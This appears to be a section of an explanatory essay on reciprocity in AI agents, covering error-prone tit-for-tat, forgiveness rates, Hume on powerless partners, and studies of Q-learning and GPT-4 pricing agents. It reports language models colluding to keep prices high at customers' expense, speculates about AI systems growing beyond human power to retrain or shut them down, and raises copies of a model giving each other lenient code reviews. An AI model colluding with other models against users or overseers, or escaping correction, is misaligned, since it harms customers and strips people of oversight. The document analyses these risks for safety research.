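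## Errors, partners who cannot repay, and collusion

If a comparison like this showed that a reward had produced lasting reciprocity, the designer might still dislike the results, because reciprocity can cause harm even when it works as intended. The simplest example is a pair of tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes.

### How rare mistakes undo tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat can't end retaliation that began by accident. If we both use it and I defect by mistake while you cooperate, you defect in the next round while I return to cooperating, and we keep taking turns defecting. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lead to mutual defection, which we then both keep copying.

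Each of my moves copies your previous move, which copied my move before that. A game therefore contains two separate chains of copying. If each move goes wrong with probability *ε*, and both players mean to cooperate at the start, then:

chance that a player cooperates in round *t* = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2*ε*)^*t*

However small *ε* is, this chance falls towards ½. The two chains don't affect each other, so our moves end up like two independent coin tosses. We spend a quarter of our time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Two players who choose at random get the same average (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

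Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. The formula gives these average payoffs:

| Round | One slip in 100 moves | One slip in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.38 |

The ten-round games that researchers often give language models are too short to show much of this. It would matter more for agents that deal with each other thousands of times.

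### How much to forgive

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity solves the problem without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat, which Nowak and Sigmund later studied, always returns cooperation and forgives a fixed share of defections. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. Molander's rate is:

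forgiveness rate = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

The first limit deters a single defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, one defection gains me 2 points, and your retaliation in the next round costs me 3. I don't profit as long as you retaliate at least two-thirds of the time, so you can forgive up to 1/3. The second limit deters constant defection, which earns 5 points when you forgive and 1 when you don't. Its average stays at or below 3 if you forgive no more than 1/2 of the time. The smaller limit is 1/3. (The encyclopedia prints 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it gives yields 1/3.)

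With one slip in 100 moves, two players who forgive at this rate average 2.97 points in a long game. Forgiving loses them points when they meet a defector. The table compares generous tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat and two other strategies that can recover from mistakes. The first column is for games with rare slips, and the other two are for games with none.

| Strategy | Against its own kind | Against a constant defector | What the defector earns |
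|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Nearly 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Nearly 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Nearly 3 | 1 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. If both players use it, they each defect once after a mistake and then resume cooperation. But it also cooperates with a constant defector every other round.

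Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing, accepts one retaliation and then cooperates. This repairs mistakes without giving anything to defectors, but both players have to agree about what happened. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) shows that the strategy fails when a player misperceives a move. If I wrongly believe that you defected, I punish you, you see my punishment as unprovoked, and we retaliate in turn for an average of 2.5 points. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from misperceptions as well as mistaken moves. A designer therefore needs to know whether agents are more likely to make mistakes in their own actions or to misread their partner's.

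Generosity also makes it harder for cooperation to get started. In a long game where everyone meets everyone, even a few tit-for-tat players outscore constant defectors. By the payoffs in the table, generous players must make up more than a third of the population to do so. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations, most populations ended in constant defection unless they included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. That strategy drove out the defectors and was then replaced by a more generous one.

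Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced this sequence with 121 strategies. Near-perfect tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections then replaced tit-for-tat in turn. When players met only their neighbours on a grid, the best forgiveness rate appeared to be 2/3. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), when players move alternately, others can exploit forgiveness if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and forgiveness fails in populations dominated by exploiters.

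No single forgiveness rate therefore suits every population, but some language models seem to forgive too little for a long relationship. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 forgave only 4.5% of defections. If it responded only to the last move, at the rates measured in those tests, two copies playing a long game would cooperate just 38% of the time and average about 2 points per round with Axelrod's payoffs. Actual cooperation may be higher, since those rates may understate how readily the model forgives a mistake.

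### Partners who can neither reward nor punish

Forgiveness gives a partner another chance to cooperate, but some partners cannot repay help. If you can't respond to me at all, your reciprocity index is 0, and by Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, helping you never benefits me.

The philosopher David Hume described this case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property against us. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to parties who are roughly equal, so only compassion would restrain us in our treatment of these creatures.

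The reciprocity signals in earlier sections treat such a partner in different ways. These are predictions from the formulas, not experimental results:

- A powerless partner can't change the balance that Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator keeps, so only the agent's own acts do. After helping the partner, the agent can earn reward by harming it, and the reverse, so the partner gets no lasting protection.
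- The betrayal penalty of Tennant and colleagues applies only after the partner has cooperated. A partner that never gets to move receives no protection.
- The niceness network of Eccles and colleagues learns what is harmful from what the partner does to the agent. If nothing the partner does affects the agent, the network may rate the agent's own harmful acts as harmless. A hand-written score would penalise the agent for harming a partner that has harmed nobody, but it would also penalise unreturned help.
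- The Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that its partner is of its own kind. A partner with no choices supplies no evidence, so the agent keeps helping whenever the cost to itself is less than half the partner's gain. The designer's choice of starting belief protects the partner here.

Some existing results suggest the same thing. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained had to learn to defect against programs that didn't respond to them, including programs that often cooperated. The last round of a game is a brief version of Hume's case, because the partner can no longer reward or punish anyone. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The dictator games described earlier show that language models can be generous when they get nothing in return, but one model gave less than half as much when prompted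 to be selfish as when prompted to be generous.

### When people are the weaker party

People can now retrain an AI system, switch it off or stop paying for it. If AI systems became so capable that people could do none of these things and had nothing else to offer, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures. A system that cooperated only for what it got in return would then have no reason to treat people well.

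If every partner in training can repay, a system that cares about its partners may behave the same way as one that only expects a return. Their behaviour would differ only with a partner who couldn't repay. A designer could test for the difference by training a model with partners who can reward or punish it, then removing a partner's ability to do so and telling the model about the change.

Reputation could protect partners who cannot repay, but only if others learn of their mistreatment and care about it. Under the stricter norms in the donation games, refusing to help a recipient in good standing damages the donor's reputation, even if that recipient could never repay. But in those games the recipient also reports what the donor did. A partner who can't report mistreatment needs a witness who can. Powerful agents who don't care about a weak group could keep good reputations among themselves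 while all mistreating it.

Hume described a similar case. He wrote that men in many nations were together strong enough to keep women in a condition like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and gain a share of society's rights. In his account, the weaker side's protection depended on the stronger side failing to stay united.

Institutions are a more dependable answer. A court can punish an adult who harms a child, even though the child can't retaliate. Laws and shared enforcement give individually weak people a collective power to punish, so reciprocity can work for them again. But the institution has to remain stronger than the party it restrains and be able to operate without that party's help. This is a reason to set up controls on AI systems while people still have the power to enforce them.

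The remaining option is to give the agent some concern for others that doesn't depend on repayment. Hume relied on compassion here, but he also gave an example of it failing. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves so superior to the native peoples of the Americas that they abandoned justice and even humanity in treating them.

Selfish partners can exploit an agent with a fixed concern for their payoffs, as earlier sections explained, but keeping that concern small can prevent this. Suppose an agent adds 0.2 times its partner's payoff to its own. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the agent, and defecting is worth 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. The agent therefore defects, and the defector can't exploit it. Yet the same agent would give up 1 point to save a powerless partner from losing 6.

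This protection is limited, because the same agent would take 1 point for itself if the partner lost only 4 as a result. To protect weak partners more fully, a designer would have to raise the weight, and above 0.25 the agent would start cooperating with defectors. An agent that could tell whether a partner was unable or just unwilling to repay could use a higher weight for those who were unable, but selfish partners would then gain by pretending to be helpless.

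### Learning algorithms that keep prices high

Cooperation among the strong can also harm others. For two competing shops, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Each shop gains by undercutting the other, but both do worse if both undercut. Customers pay the higher prices when the shops cooperate, but they aren't players in this game.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated a pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Two simulated firms with a unit cost of 1 sold similar products, and each repeatedly chose one of 15 prices. At the competitive price, about 1.473, neither firm could gain from a one-off change in its own price. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.925. Each firm knew both firms' previous prices and used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the long-term reward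 from each choice (its Q-value). Each firm's only reward was its own profit.

After two million steps, 1,024 pairs of firms had raised their prices, on average, 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This is about 1.775, or 20% above the competitive price. If both firms charge this average price, the experiment's demand formula gives these results per potential customer:

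| | Competitive price | Average learned price |
|---|---|---|
| Potential customers who buy | 94% | 83% |
| Profit of both firms together | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Change in customers' benefit | – | −0.27 |

The firms gain about 0.20 (before rounding), while customers lose 0.27 because they pay more or don't buy at all. A researcher who measured only the firms' payoffs would count this as successful cooperation.

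Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to reward and punishment. When they forced one firm to undercut for one period, the other lowered its price, and then both prices recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern, with prices recovering in 98.2% of pairs. But they also froze the firms' policies and ran further tests, which cast doubt on this explanation:

- When they forced a firm to raise its price, its rival usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut.
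- In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their recovery after an undercut doesn't show that the firms were enforcing an agreement.
- A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a firm that chose the best possible strategy against its frozen partner would have increased its profit by 17.5% on average.
- When they paired firms from different training runs, the price increase over the competitive level shrank by 80%.

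In this experiment, high prices seem to have lasted because the firms had stopped trying alternatives. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learning firms keep charging the high price whatever their rivals do, and that under others they learn to punish a price cut with permanent retaliation.

The frozen firms do badly on the tests of stable cooperation, because an exploiter could profit from them and their cooperation mostly disappears with new partners. These weaknesses are good for customers, since an agent trained to reciprocate reliably with strangers and resist exploiters could be better at keeping prices high.

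Separating the firms may also help customers only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues paired firms with new partners and let them keep learning, the firms' extra profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can reach high prices without this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 periods. They told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate, and the instructions didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was a computer.

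The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore risky options and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but were clearly higher with the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price. The firms' combined profits with that prompt came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues later found that the main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

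The models' behaviour resembled reciprocity. On average, a model lowered or raised its price after its competitor did the same, and the effect faded over several periods. This pattern was stronger with the first prompt. Price movements alone can't show why the models responded this way, so Fish and colleagues also examined the plans each model wrote for itself. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

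They then returned to early points in the finished games and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation can raise prices, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the original increase, because the 239 sentences came from a total of 88,419, and a model can respond to a competitor without writing about price wars.

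A company could therefore unintentionally deploy an agent that colludes at its customers' expense, because an instruction to value the long run and avoid needless conflict would sound sensible to the company.

### Cooperation between similar models

Both pricing experiments relied on repeated play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that language models may cooperate even in a single game if they believe they are alike. The researchers gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for their similarity to the other player.

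Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine models defected every time at 0% and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. Each of these rates comes from only ten answers.

This cooperation doesn't come from reciprocity, since neither player has treated the other well or badly. Many of the models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that you reason as I do with probability *b*, and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* to me on average and defecting is worth 1, so I cooperate if *b* is above ½. Philosophers disagree about this argument.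 Critics object that my choice doesn't cause yours, and conclude that I should defect however similar we are.

The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores even when the prompt said they came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. An exploiter could use a false score to induce cooperation and then defect.

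Even when the signal is accurate, the cooperation it rewards may harm someone else. Many companies use the same few models, so two competing sellers could easily have nearly identical pricing agents. If each agent expects the other to match its choice, both may set high prices from the first day, with no history of retaliation for a regulator to find. A similar problem could arise inside one company if a model reviews code written by another copy of itself and treats a lenient review as cooperation.

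Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, but their games had no customers or users to harm. They also found that similarity-based cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, so the risk of collusion may be lower in markets with many sellers.

A designer could include effects on outsiders in the reward. In the pricing example, counting customers' losses equally with the firms' gains would turn the firms' apparent success into a net loss of about 0.07 per potential customer. But the designer would have to estimate those effects. Outsiders may also have little to offer the agents in return, so a reward based only on reciprocity between the agents would give their losses no weight.
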